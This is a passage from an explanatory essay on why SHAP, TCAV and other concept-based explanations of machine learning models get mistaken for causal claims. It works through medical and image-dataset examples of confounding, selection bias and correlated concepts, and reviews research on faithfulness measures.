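The 42.5% may include cases with no causal claim, because the reviewers counted even the statement that a feature "is associated with" the real outcome as misuse. But they also looked for recommendations to managers drawn directly from the explanations, and such recommendations make sense only if the features are causes.

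Wang and colleagues object to some uses of explanations in research, but they recommend them as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Some scientists already use them this way. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a literature search in which at least 56 of 1,151 papers (4.9%) used model explanations for scientific discovery, 39 of them with SHAP.

In their survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey list three causal misstatements that they say have all appeared in published applied papers, though they give no references or counts. These are that a feature caused the prediction, that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. The first two are about the model and the third is about the world, but the second can be false even for the model. In the cough example, the cough's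 Shapley value for a smoker was 9.3 points, but removing the cough lowered her prediction by 14.6 points.

Researchers also overstate causes in work that doesn't involve explaining a model. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study of 194,631 social-science articles whose designs generally can't support causal claims. On average, 46% of them used causal language in the title or abstract, and the annual share has risen from 20% in 2000 to 60%. In an experiment with 1,105 people, readers often judged that abstracts with such language provided causal evidence.

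### Is a warning enough?

One view is that the explanations are sound, and that readers are at fault and only need to be reminded that correlation isn't causation. The second salary experiment supports this view, since a note of a few sentences cancelled the effect of the explanations. The medical reviews also support part of it, since they found that researchers drew causal conclusions from ordinary statistical models. The error therefore doesn't depend on any special form of explanation.

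The other view is that the form of an explanation encourages the error. Tešić and Hahn point to psychological research in which people use counterfactuals to judge causes. In one study, a runner takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know of an alternative without this side effect than if the alternative would also have caused fatigue. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, also found signs that counterfactual explanations help people reason about which features causally affect a system's decisions. This helps someone who wants to understand the system but could mislead someone who wants to change the outcome.

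The wording in the salary experiments makes this confusion easy. "If Tom had owned an office plant" describes a change in Tom's life, but the system would only have received a different form entry. An explanation could refer to the entry instead, for example "if the form had listed an office plant". Tešić and Hahn did not test such a version, so their results don't show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

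Published papers give some idea of how warnings work outside experiments. Some warn readers clearly and consistently. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a paper on predicting live births after fertility treatment, states that a high SHAP score for a feature is not evidence that changing the feature would change the chance of a birth. It presents the scores as an aid to transparency and to communication with patients.

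Other papers warn against reading explanations as causal but still encourage that reading. *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus* says that SHAP values do not show biological causes. It then ranks six "modifiable features", including diet, sleep and smoking, and simulates changes to the model's inputs. Its stated purpose is screening, but a doctor deciding only whom to test does not need to know which features a patient can modify. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* gives a similar warning, then suggests that explanations may help guide treatment, although it calls this use exploratory.

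Mistaking a correlated feature for a cause could be dangerous in intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of models for patients with sepsis, found that 64 studies reported explanations, but few showed how these would change what clinicians do. Such explanations often include treatment with vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. The dose may predict death because sicker patients need more of the drug. A doctor who reduced the dose to lower the predicted risk could kill the patient.

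A warning therefore seems worth including but not sufficient. The note in the salary experiment worked, but people saw it again just before they gave their advice. A sentence in a paper's discussion section is much easier to miss. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people given only a general note about what the explanation communicates missed most of its limits. They did better when the chatbot told them which of their inferences failed and why, and better still when it also gave them the information they were looking for.

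Xuan and colleagues could answer questions about the model by running another explanation method on it. But someone who wants to know what to change needs information that is hard to supply. A patient who asks whether treating her cough would lower her risk of cancer needs an estimate of the cough's effect on that risk, and no further explanation of the same model can provide one.

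## Why concepts occur together

A concept can correlate with an outcome for at least five reasons, and only some of them mean that changing the concept would change the outcome.

| Structure | Graph | Medical case | What changing the concept does to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | concept → outcome | Smoking and lung cancer | Changes it |
| Common cause | concept ← third factor → outcome | Stained fingers and lung cancer, both caused by smoking | Nothing |
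| Effect of the outcome | outcome → concept | Coughing and lung cancer | Nothing |
| Intermediate step | concept → step → outcome | Asthma, intensive care and survival | Changes it, if the step can respond |
| Selection | concept → admission ← outcome | Two unrelated diseases among hospital patients | Nothing |

### Causes, common causes and effects

Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Smoking causes cancer by damaging lung cells, so smoking is an indirect cause in a graph that has a variable for that damage. In a similar case from chest x-rays, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) often makes nearby lung tissue collapse (atelectasis), according to *VisualCheXbert* (2021), a paper on labelling x-rays. If the fluid caused the collapse, draining it should help the lung expand again.

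The same paper describes a common cause. Heart failure can produce both fluid in the lungs (edema) and a widened shadow around the heart, so either finding helps to predict the other. Treating the heart failure could improve both, but a treatment that only cleared the fluid would not make the heart smaller.

Some concepts occur with an outcome because the outcome leads to them. For example, when air leaks into the chest and a lung collapses (pneumothorax), doctors may insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a dataset in which more than 70% of pneumothorax cases have such a tube. In the test images of another public collection, 63% of those with pneumothorax show a drain, compared with 46% of those without, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen,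 Sydendal and colleagues, 2026). The second figure comes from an automatic labeller and may be too low. Pedersen and colleagues checked five of the images and found that three labelled "no drain" did contain one.

A drain, like the vasopressors in intensive care, is a treatment, so removing it to lower the predicted risk could do harm. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) adds that patients with a drain are already being treated and so are at much lower risk. A model that relies on drains will be best at detecting these patients, who need detection least.

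### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of a misleading intermediate step comes from a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The predictions were meant to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but another method produced rules that people could read. One of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

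Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma pattern, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women may also have received more aggressive treatment, in which case a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but a researcher could change the weight for asthma by hand.

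Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. It again associated asthma with a lower risk of death, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. None of the 46 features recorded intensive care, so the model could not account for it.

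Some invented death rates show how the pattern can arise.

| Patients | Death rate with intensive care | Death rate without | Share who receive it | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 6% | 20% | 90% | 7.4% |
| No asthma | 4% | 12% | 10% | 11.2% |

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous at either level of care, but the overall death rate is lower among people with asthma. A model without data on the level of care would correctly predict a 7.4% death rate for them. If a hospital sent them home because of this low prediction, 20% would die.

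In these invented hospitals, the asthma rule is more than a correlation, because asthma lowers the risk of death by causing the extra care. It would be a mistake to conclude that a patient at low risk doesn't need the care, since the care is the reason for the low risk. The third premise of the reader's argument, that the prediction still tracks the outcome after someone acts, therefore fails here even though asthma is a cause of the lower risk.

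### Selection

Two concepts can be correlated in a dataset even though neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Suppose two diseases, A and B, are independent and each affect 20% of people, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them. Of 10,000 people, the hospital admits 3,600: 400 with both diseases, 1,600 with only A and 1,600 with only B. Among those admitted, only 20% of the patients with A have B, while all of the patients without A have it, so the two diseases are negatively correlated in the hospital's data.

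Among the admitted patients with B, 20% also have A, the same share as in the population. All of those without B have A, because otherwise they would not have been admitted. The correlation between the two diseases is 0 in the population and −0.8 in the hospital.

A model trained on the hospital's records would learn that a patient without B is certain to have A. Curing someone of B would not give them A, so the prediction would fail after an intervention. Even without an intervention, it would fail outside the hospital, where only 20% of people without B have A. The glucose reading in the breakfast example corresponds to hospital admission here.

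Real collections of x-rays include only people whom a doctor had a reason to x-ray. *VisualCheXbert* found that when a radiologist's report mentioned a fracture, the image was less likely to show a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. The paper suggests this is because patients with fractures often come from the emergency department, whereas many devices are found in intensive care. A broken rib clearly doesn't prevent someone from needing a breathing tube, but the same pattern between two less familiar findings could easily be mistaken for cause and effect.

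### Co-occurrence in common datasets

Much research on concept-based models uses CheXpert, a collection of more than 220,000 chest x-rays. In *C2A*, Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues (2026) counted how often five of the dataset's findings occur together. Atelectasis appears in 64% of images with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and pleural effusion appears in 51% of images with edema.

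These figures need to be compared with the base rates. According to counts in *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021), pleural effusion is present or possible in about 45% of all CheXpert images, so the 51% reflects only a weak association. Combining the two sources gives a base rate of about 31% for atelectasis, so it is about twice as common as usual when there is consolidation.

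*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) gives two examples of related concepts: patients with lung lesions tend to have support devices, and birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails. It doesn't report how often either pair occurs together. Support devices appear in 56% of CheXpert images and lung lesions in fewer than 4%. More than half of the patients with lesions would therefore have a device even if the two were unrelated.

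In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) measured correlations between the bird concepts that Koh and colleagues used. Of the 5,095 pairs they could evaluate, 119 had a correlation of at least 0.6, and 4,011 were between −0.2 and 0.2. The strongest correlations were between the colours of neighbouring parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. A bird's genes are a common cause of both colours, so dyeing the forehead would not change the crown.

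Correlations can also come from human design. In a German collection of traffic signs that Heidemann and colleagues studied, the octagonal shape and the word "stop" each appear only on the stop sign. In CelebA, a collection of face pictures, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports two blocks of correlated attributes, one associated with men and one with women. A concept detector trained on such data may learn to recognise one concept by detecting another.

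### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

A correlation alone doesn't reveal which structure produced it. Consider again the 10,000 invented people in the cough example, ignoring smoking. A computer could generate their records in two ways:

- **Cancer first.** Give 3.7% of people cancer, then give a cough to 80% of those with cancer and 18.4% of the others.
- **Cough first.** Give 20.7% of people a cough, then give cancer to 14.3% of those who cough and 0.9% of the others.

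Both procedures produce the same table, with 296 people who have both cancer and a cough. But stopping every cough would leave all 370 cancers in the first case and reduce them to about 93 in the second. More records would not help, because any table of two variables can be built in either order:

P(cough) × P(cancer | cough) = P(cancer) × P(cough | cancer)

A third variable sometimes helps explain why two concepts occur together. If smoking causes both stained fingers and cancer, stains and cancer are correlated in the population, but not among smokers or non-smokers considered separately. The same would be true if stained fingers made people smoke and smoking caused cancer. The data can't distinguish these two explanations, but knowing how fingers become stained rules out the second.

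Selection produces a different pattern, since diseases A and B are correlated only among admitted patients and not in the whole population. An analyst would need records of the whole population to see this, because the hospital's records cover only the patients it admitted. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* that data alone don't determine a unique complete causal graph. Algorithms that learn graphs from data therefore need further assumptions or expert knowledge to determine the remaining arrows.

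### Near-duplicate concepts

When two concepts almost always occur together, even their weights in a model are largely arbitrary. Suppose a model predicts a bird species from a weighted sum that includes two concepts:

score = w₁ × (grey wings) + w₂ × (grey tail)

If every bird in the data has either both the wing feature and a grey tail or neither, only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. A bird's score is the same whether the wing and tail weights are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, ½ and ½, or 10 and −9. An explanation based on the first pair would attribute the prediction to the wings alone, while in one based on the last pair, a grey tail would count strongly against the species.

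In real data, correlated concepts usually differ in a few cases, and the estimated weights depend on those cases. For a linear model with two concepts, a correlation of r multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²). This factor is about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6, 5 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. Most pairs of bird concepts are therefore harmless on their own, although a concept can still be nearly redundant given several others.

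The traffic signs are a more extreme case. Heidemann and colleagues defined 43 concepts, which form 903 pairs. The test images included all four combinations (both concepts, neither, only the first and only the second) for only 18 of these pairs. The other pairs were each missing at least one combination, so the test images can't be used to check a model's predictions for the missing combinations.

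Removing one of the correlated concepts doesn't solve the problem. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining their model would change the scores of some remaining features. For example, retraining without "asthma" could shift part of its apparent benefit to a related feature such as wheezing.

### When a model's response does indicate a cause

Cheng and colleagues worked out when the usual test, changing one feature and observing the prediction, does identify causes. They measure a feature's average effect on the prediction with all other features held fixed, which in the cough example was 9.5 points for coughing and 4.9 for smoking. They prove that this average response is different from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four premises hold:

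1. A causal graph produced the data, and variables are independent in the data exactly where the graph implies it.
2. The model reproduces the probability of the outcome exactly for every combination of features.
3. The data include every relevant variable.
4. No feature is an effect of the outcome.

The first premise fails if two effects cancel out. If 63% of the invented asthma patients received intensive care instead of 90%, their death rate would be 11.2%, the same as for everyone else, and asthma would look irrelevant. Such exact cancellation is unlikely. Duplicated concepts are a more common problem. If two concepts always agree, then once one is known, the other adds no information, whichever is the cause.

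A model can be highly accurate without matching the true probabilities, as the second premise requires. Cheng and colleagues trained two kinds of model on simulated car insurance data in which the cost of a claim had three direct causes: the damage to the car, its value and theft. Both models were 98.6% accurate. In one, the six features with the largest responses all described direct causes. In the other, features describing the severity of the accident ranked fourth and fifth, ahead of theft, although severity is not a direct cause. The two models can't both have matched the true probabilities. Pedersen and colleagues trained classifiers on real x-rays for three tasks. These ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 84% to 91% of the time, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated in all three tasks.

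Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded variables are common in practice, so the third premise rarely holds in full. They tested weaker versions of it on random graphs. When every variable was recorded, the features with a response agreed almost completely with the true direct causes. When two to six variables were missing but each missing cause had a recorded cause or effect, agreement was between about 84% and 99%. When the missing causes were unconnected to any recorded feature, agreement fell further, to 70% in one setting with six such causes. These figures need some caution because the published formula for agreement can never give a value below 100%, so it must contain a misprint.

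More importantly, the 84% to 99% includes stand-ins for missing causes as successes. If nobody had recorded smoking, a response to stained fingers would count as correct, because the stains are an effect of smoking, the missing direct cause. That is reasonable for checking whether a model has picked up the right information, but for deciding what to change, it mistakes a correlated concept for a cause.

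The fourth premise is the easiest to check, since experts usually know what comes before and after an outcome. It rules out the cough, and without that feature the model's response to smoking would be 9.0 points, equal to smoking's effect on cancer. But the premise fails for most medical images, where the model infers a disease from its visible signs. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by treating the label as the outcome, since what is visible in an image causes someone to label it. A response then shows what the labelling depends on, but not how to prevent the disease.

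Even when all four premises hold, an indirect cause gets a response of zero. If a model had an exact record of the lung damage through which smoking causes cancer, it would show no response to smoking, although never smoking would still prevent the damage. In the asthma case, however, recording the intermediate step would help. Without information on intensive care, the model's prediction is 3.8 points lower for patients with asthma. With that information, the prediction for patients with asthma would be 2 points higher among those in intensive care and 8 points higher among those not in intensive care, which a hospital needs to know before sending anyone home.

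## Explanations that credit a concept the model does not use

The model in the cough example did respond to coughing, so the reader's second premise, that the prediction depends on the concept, was true. Suppose the hospital instead uses a model whose only input is whether a patient smokes. It predicts 10% for every smoker and 1% for everyone else. Among people who cough, about 64% smoke, and the average prediction is 6.7%. Among people who don't cough, 21% smoke, and the average is 2.9%. An explanation that compared these averages would give coughing a score of 3.8 points, although adding or removing a cough would never change a prediction.

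### How correlation gets into TCAV scores

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to measure how sensitive a network is to a concept. Its score is the share of pictures in a class for which moving one layer's activations slightly in the concept's direction would raise the class score. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst fits a linear classifier that separates the layer's activations for striped pictures from those for random pictures. The direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough.

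A concept score of 0.5 means no effect, because a meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. Even a random set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with new random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

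The test does not rule out correlated concepts. The linear classifier can use anything that differs between the two sets of pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because chief executives often wear suits. Such a difference appears in every repetition, so it produces a stable score that passes the test.

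The model that uses only smoking is an extreme case. Suppose one of its layers has a single activation, which is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. A classifier trained on this layer to detect "cough" can separate people who cough from those who don't only by whether they smoke. The direction for "cough" therefore points towards smoking, every step along it raises the prediction, and "cough" gets the maximum score of 1. This false score arises because the network does not represent coughing. If the layer also had a second activation for coughing, which the model did not use for its prediction, the classifier could use that activation instead, and a step along the resulting direction would not change the prediction.

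### Coloured bars and pasted objects

Goyal and colleagues tested whether this happens in trained networks. Their causal concept effect is the average change in the output when an experimenter sets the concept. It avoids this error, but measuring it requires pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, so they began with pictures they could draw themselves.

Each picture showed one bar, and a network had to tell whether it was horizontal or vertical. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green. Goyal and colleagues could repaint a bar without changing its position or width, so they could measure the effect of colour exactly. They then varied how often each colour appeared in each class.

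In a second test, the researchers pasted a cut-out object, always the same size and in the same place, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because networks easily confuse them. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks did not use the object.

| Pictures | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Difference in averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
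| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The difference in averages is calculated in the same way as the 3.8 points for coughing, and in the first row it comes almost entirely from the makeup of the picture collection. If the two classes are equally large, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal. A network that classified every bar correctly by its orientation would therefore show a difference of 0.20 between the colours, close to the reported 0.21. When the split is 99% to 1%, the network does use colour, but the difference in averages still overstates the effect by more than two thirds.

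### Can the scales be compared?

The 0.76 for TCAV and the 0.21 measure different things, so they can't be compared as sizes of error. TCAV counts how often a step raises the class score and ignores by how much, so a network whose score rose by a millionth for every picture would get a 1.

Papers also differ in which TCAV score means no effect. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) rescales the original score q as |q − 0.5| / 0.5, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means a consistent effect in either direction. On this scale, 0.76 becomes 0.52 and 0.723 becomes 0.45. It is unclear whether Goyal and colleagues' figures need this correction, because they also report a TCAV score of zero for bars whose colours were equally common in both classes. On the original scale, a score of zero would mean a strong negative influence.

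Looking only at the order of the scores avoids most of these problems, but a concept that the network ignores can still outscore one that it uses. In another of their tests, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The network learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was zero, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. Colour scored lower, at 0.96, in the second row of the table, where repainting the bars changed the output by 0.39 on average.

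The TCAV score of 1.0 may still be technically correct, because TCAV measures the class score before the network converts it into a probability. When a network is already almost certain, the class score can rise without visibly changing the probability, so colour may have had a slight, consistent influence inside the network that made no difference to the output. Even then, the 1.0 would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether repainting a bar changes the prediction.

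### An image generator and two control tests

Most concepts are harder to change than the colour of a bar. For these, Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, an image generator that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from the code, a class label and a value for the concept. In one method, they generated two pictures from the same random code with different concept values. In the other, they encoded a real picture and rebuilt it with the concept reversed. In both, they compared the classifier's outputs for the two pictures.

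Across four versions each of the bars and the rooms, estimates from the generated pairs were within about 0.06 of the true effect. The edited pictures often gave estimates that were far too low, such as 0.04 for bars where the true effect was 0.39. A developer who relied on the edited pictures would have wrongly concluded that the network ignored colour.

Goyal and colleagues also tried the generator on celebrity photographs, with a classifier that distinguished men from women. In one version of the training data, 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. Removing the glasses from one test picture lowered the classifier's probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40.

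The generator learns from the same biased pictures as the classifier, so it can reproduce the problem it is meant to solve. If most bicycles in those pictures appear next to cars, the generator may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle, and the estimated effect of "bicycle" will then include the effect of the car. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out and propose two control tests.

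The first control uses the class label itself as the concept, which must have a large effect if the classifier is accurate. On pictures of coloured digits, this effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2. The second control is a dummy concept assigned to half of the pictures at random, so it must have no effect. Its estimated effect was 0.003.

The estimates can pass a control and still be wrong, although failing one suggests that they are. The dummy test is also rather easy to pass because the dummy is unrelated to everything in the pictures, so even a generator that adds cars to bicycles would pass. A harder control is a concept that correlates with the class but is known to have no influence, like colour in the first row of the table. For colour, the two uses of the generator gave estimates of 0.02 and 0.00.

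### Why TCAV passed its own test

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they knew roughly what the network used, and TCAV did well. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then removed the captions. A network that still recognised the pictures must have relied mainly on the images.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable, and the image's TCAV score rose too. But 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction, identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

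One of these networks was trained on pictures whose captions always matched them, so caption and picture were perfectly correlated. TCAV probably succeeded because Kim and colleagues found the direction for each caption using pictures in which they had randomly shuffled every pixel outside the caption. The word "cab" therefore appeared without a cab, and the linear classifier could not use the cab to detect the word.

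When the examples do contain the correlation, the correlated concept can get a high score. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on pictures of simple shapes to recognise, among other things, striped triangles. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers. When only triangles could be red, the direction for "red" became more similar to the direction for "triangle", and "red" got a high score as well.

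Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably did not use colour, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test pictures. Repainting a shape would have given stronger evidence. Since every red shape was a triangle, the network could have used red as an additional sign of a triangle without making a mistake.

They don't recommend abandoning TCAV, but they advise analysts to calculate scores for several layers, compare the directions of related concepts, and remember that a high score may be due to a correlated concept. The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. For a class of solid red squares, "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next.

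Their test on skin cancer images suggests also checking how accurate the concept classifiers are. Even in the better of two set-ups, the classifiers for medical concepts were right only 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 80% to 90% for artefacts such as rulers. In the example of the model that reads only smoking, an analyst with equal numbers of people with and without a cough would classify 71% of them correctly from smoking alone. An accuracy of 60% to 75% is therefore poor evidence that a layer contains the concept.

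### The choice of examples

Even without a deliberate bias, different examples can produce different explanations of the same model. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two public image collections with labelled concepts to explain a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. One of their methods fits a weighted sum of concepts to the network's predictions. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when they used the first collection, ADE20k, but by plaything and road when they used the second, Pascal. "Dog" was important for cornfields in Pascal but not in ADE20k, perhaps because dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

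Ramaswamy and colleagues also found TCAV directions for 32 concepts in each collection. They compared each concept's two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was only 0.078, although the classifiers detected the concepts well in both collections. The resulting TCAV scores could still be similar, but two nearly perpendicular directions can hardly both represent the same property.

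Some explanations are also doubtful because the concepts they cite are harder to learn than the class they explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues found this for all five concepts in one explanation of "bathroom". The median score, adjusted for how common each item is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. The network may recognise a bathroom from simpler features without ever identifying the toilet or bathtub.

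They recommend choosing examples that resemble the model's training data. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it also preserves the correlations that cause false credit. Kim and colleagues' shuffled captions broke the correlation but produced pictures unlike any the network would normally receive. An analyst worried about one particular correlation has good reason to accept such pictures, or to look for natural examples in which the two concepts occur separately.

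### Better directions

Other researchers have tried to improve the direction itself. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) object that a classifier's weights show how best to separate two groups, not how the groups differ. To separate them well, a classifier also uses activations unrelated to the concept, for instance to cancel out noise. Pahde and colleagues propose a simpler direction. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

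To test this, they compared pictures that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp added to a skin image, and measured how the activations changed. Their direction was closer to this change than the classifier's direction was in every convolutional layer they examined, on three datasets.

A difference of averages removes noise that is unrelated to the concept, but it includes whatever is correlated with the concept. Suppose again that a layer records both smoking and coughing, and that the model uses only smoking, which adds 9 points to the prediction. The average activations are as follows:

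people who cough: (0.638, 1)
people who don't: (0.212, 0)
difference: (0.426, 1)

A full step in this direction raises the prediction by 0.426 × 9 = 3.8 points, the same false score that comparing averages gave. The ordinary classifier would do better here because it could rely on the activation for coughing alone, but neither method is safe in general. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* notes that both methods calculate each direction without considering the other concepts, so correlations in the data can make the directions similar. It proposes separating the directions after they are calculated.

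Rane and colleagues go further and score all concepts together. Their method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains. When several concepts explain the same variation, the one with the strongest connection gets the credit, and the others get credit only for what they add. In the smoking model, coughing alone would explain about 14% of the variation in predictions, but it explains nothing that smoking doesn't, so its score would be zero. But if nobody had recorded smoking, coughing would get the 14%. ICON would at least show that most of the variation was unexplained.

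To compare the methods, Rane and colleagues removed the 795 images that showed a microscope lens from a collection and trained a skin cancer classifier on the rest. They then pasted lenses into the images used for the explanation, increasingly often on melanomas. The model stayed the same, but a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens as the correlation between lenses and melanomas rose. A linear probe measures only how well a classifier can detect a concept in a layer. ICON attributed less than 1% to the lens in the last two layers.

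The TCAV scores for the lens stayed high throughout, which doesn't prove an error because a network can react to a mark it has never seen. A similar test with a timestamp gives stronger evidence. The timestamp's share under TCAV ranged from 0.5% to 11% across sets of images, though the model was again unchanged.

A test on brain scans, in which the model estimated people's age with an average error of 2.9 years, resembles the cough example more closely. Apart from age itself, the linear probe ranked employment status as the most important of 30 concepts. Employment status correlates with age because older people are more likely to be retired. ICON gave employment status almost no importance, and a statistical test found no significant link between it and the prediction after controlling for age and seven other concepts.

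ICON's rule for shared credit is a convention, and it could deny credit to a weaker concept that the model uses. Rane and colleagues describe the method as observational and recommend confirming its results with targeted tests. In one case, ICON suggested that a model for detecting binge drinking from brain scans relied mainly on sex. To test this, Rane and colleagues retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

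### Concepts found inside language models

In the methods described so far, a person chooses the concepts, but other methods search a network's activations for recurring patterns and present these as concepts. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, argue that such patterns often play no part in the prediction. They compare these patterns to ice cream sales, which rise with sunburn because hot weather increases both.

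They define a concept's impact as the average change in the output when the concept is set to zero. ConceptSHAP, one of the methods they tested, found ten concepts in BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. These ten concepts were enough to reconstruct 96% of the model's predictions, but removing a single concept changed this figure by only 0.06 percentage points on average. On news articles, some of ConceptSHAP's concepts consisted of words such as "one", "two" and "new", which are little help in identifying an article's topic.

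Zhao and colleagues' method adds a term to the training objective that favors concepts whose removal changes the output. For BERT on news articles, it reconstructed 99.9% of the predictions both with and without this term. But removing a concept caused a drop of 10.5 points with the term and only 3.0 without it. Two explanations can therefore reproduce a model's predictions equally well but differ in how much importance they assign to each concept.

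The higher impact partly results from optimising for the quantity that the test measures. A concept with low impact may still be relevant. If two of the ten concepts both represent sport, removing one may change little because the other remains. Zhao and colleagues also asked four people to pick the words that caused each prediction, and their method scored these words about twice as high as ConceptSHAP did. But people pick words that seem relevant to them, which may not be the words the model used. Changing the text itself would be a more direct test.

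### Measuring unfaithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, distrust tests that delete concepts. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may affect other concepts, and may produce activations that no real input would cause. They ask instead whether the explanation contains enough information to calculate the model's output:

class score ≈ Σ importance of concept k × amount of concept k in the input, summed over the concepts

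The formula is simple so that a reader can connect the explanation to the prediction. Earlier tests used the concepts to rebuild the network's activations and then ran the rest of the network on them, a calculation no reader could follow.

Kumar and Ahuja checked the tests by giving them three explanations: a perfect one copied from the network's last layer, one with random importance scores, and one with both random concepts and random importance scores. A sound test should rate these progressively worse. One earlier test rated the first two equally because it ignored the importance scores. A version of ConceptSHAP's test matched the network's top class for 9% of images when given the perfect explanation and 98% when given the completely random one. Only the new measure ranked all three correctly.

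Kumar and Ahuja then used it to test seven methods that find their own concepts in images. They measured the error on a scale from 0, where the explanation gives every class the same probability as the model, to 1, where the two sets of probabilities do not overlap. On photographs of objects, the errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.932. One method identified the model's top class for 99.7% of images but had an error of 0.384, because its probabilities differed from the model's. Each method could use only five concepts per class, and allowing more improved some methods but not others.

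This measure would reveal the flaw in an explanation of the smoking model that mentioned only coughing, because the best prediction from coughing alone is 6.7% or 2.9%, while the model always predicts 10% or 1%. However, the measure works only for a network's last layer, and it can't separate concepts that always occur together, such as grey wings and a grey tail. If a model used only the wings, an explanation that credited the tail would still reproduce every prediction. Someone would have to test the model on a bird with grey wings and a tail of another colour to find the error.

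## Concept detectors that respond to a correlated concept

Suppose that among 1,000 pictures of birds, 475 show both grey wings and a grey tail, 475 show neither, 25 show only grey wings and 25 show only a grey tail. The two concepts are both present or both absent in 95% of the pictures, and their correlation is 0.9. A detector named "grey tail" that used only the wings would be 95% accurate. It would be wrong about all 50 birds that have one concept without the other, and we can tell only from those birds which concept it responds to.

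The reader's argument first assumes that a detector responds to the concept in its name, which is false for such a detector. Dyeing a bird's tail would not change the detector's output, so it could not change a prediction based on that output.
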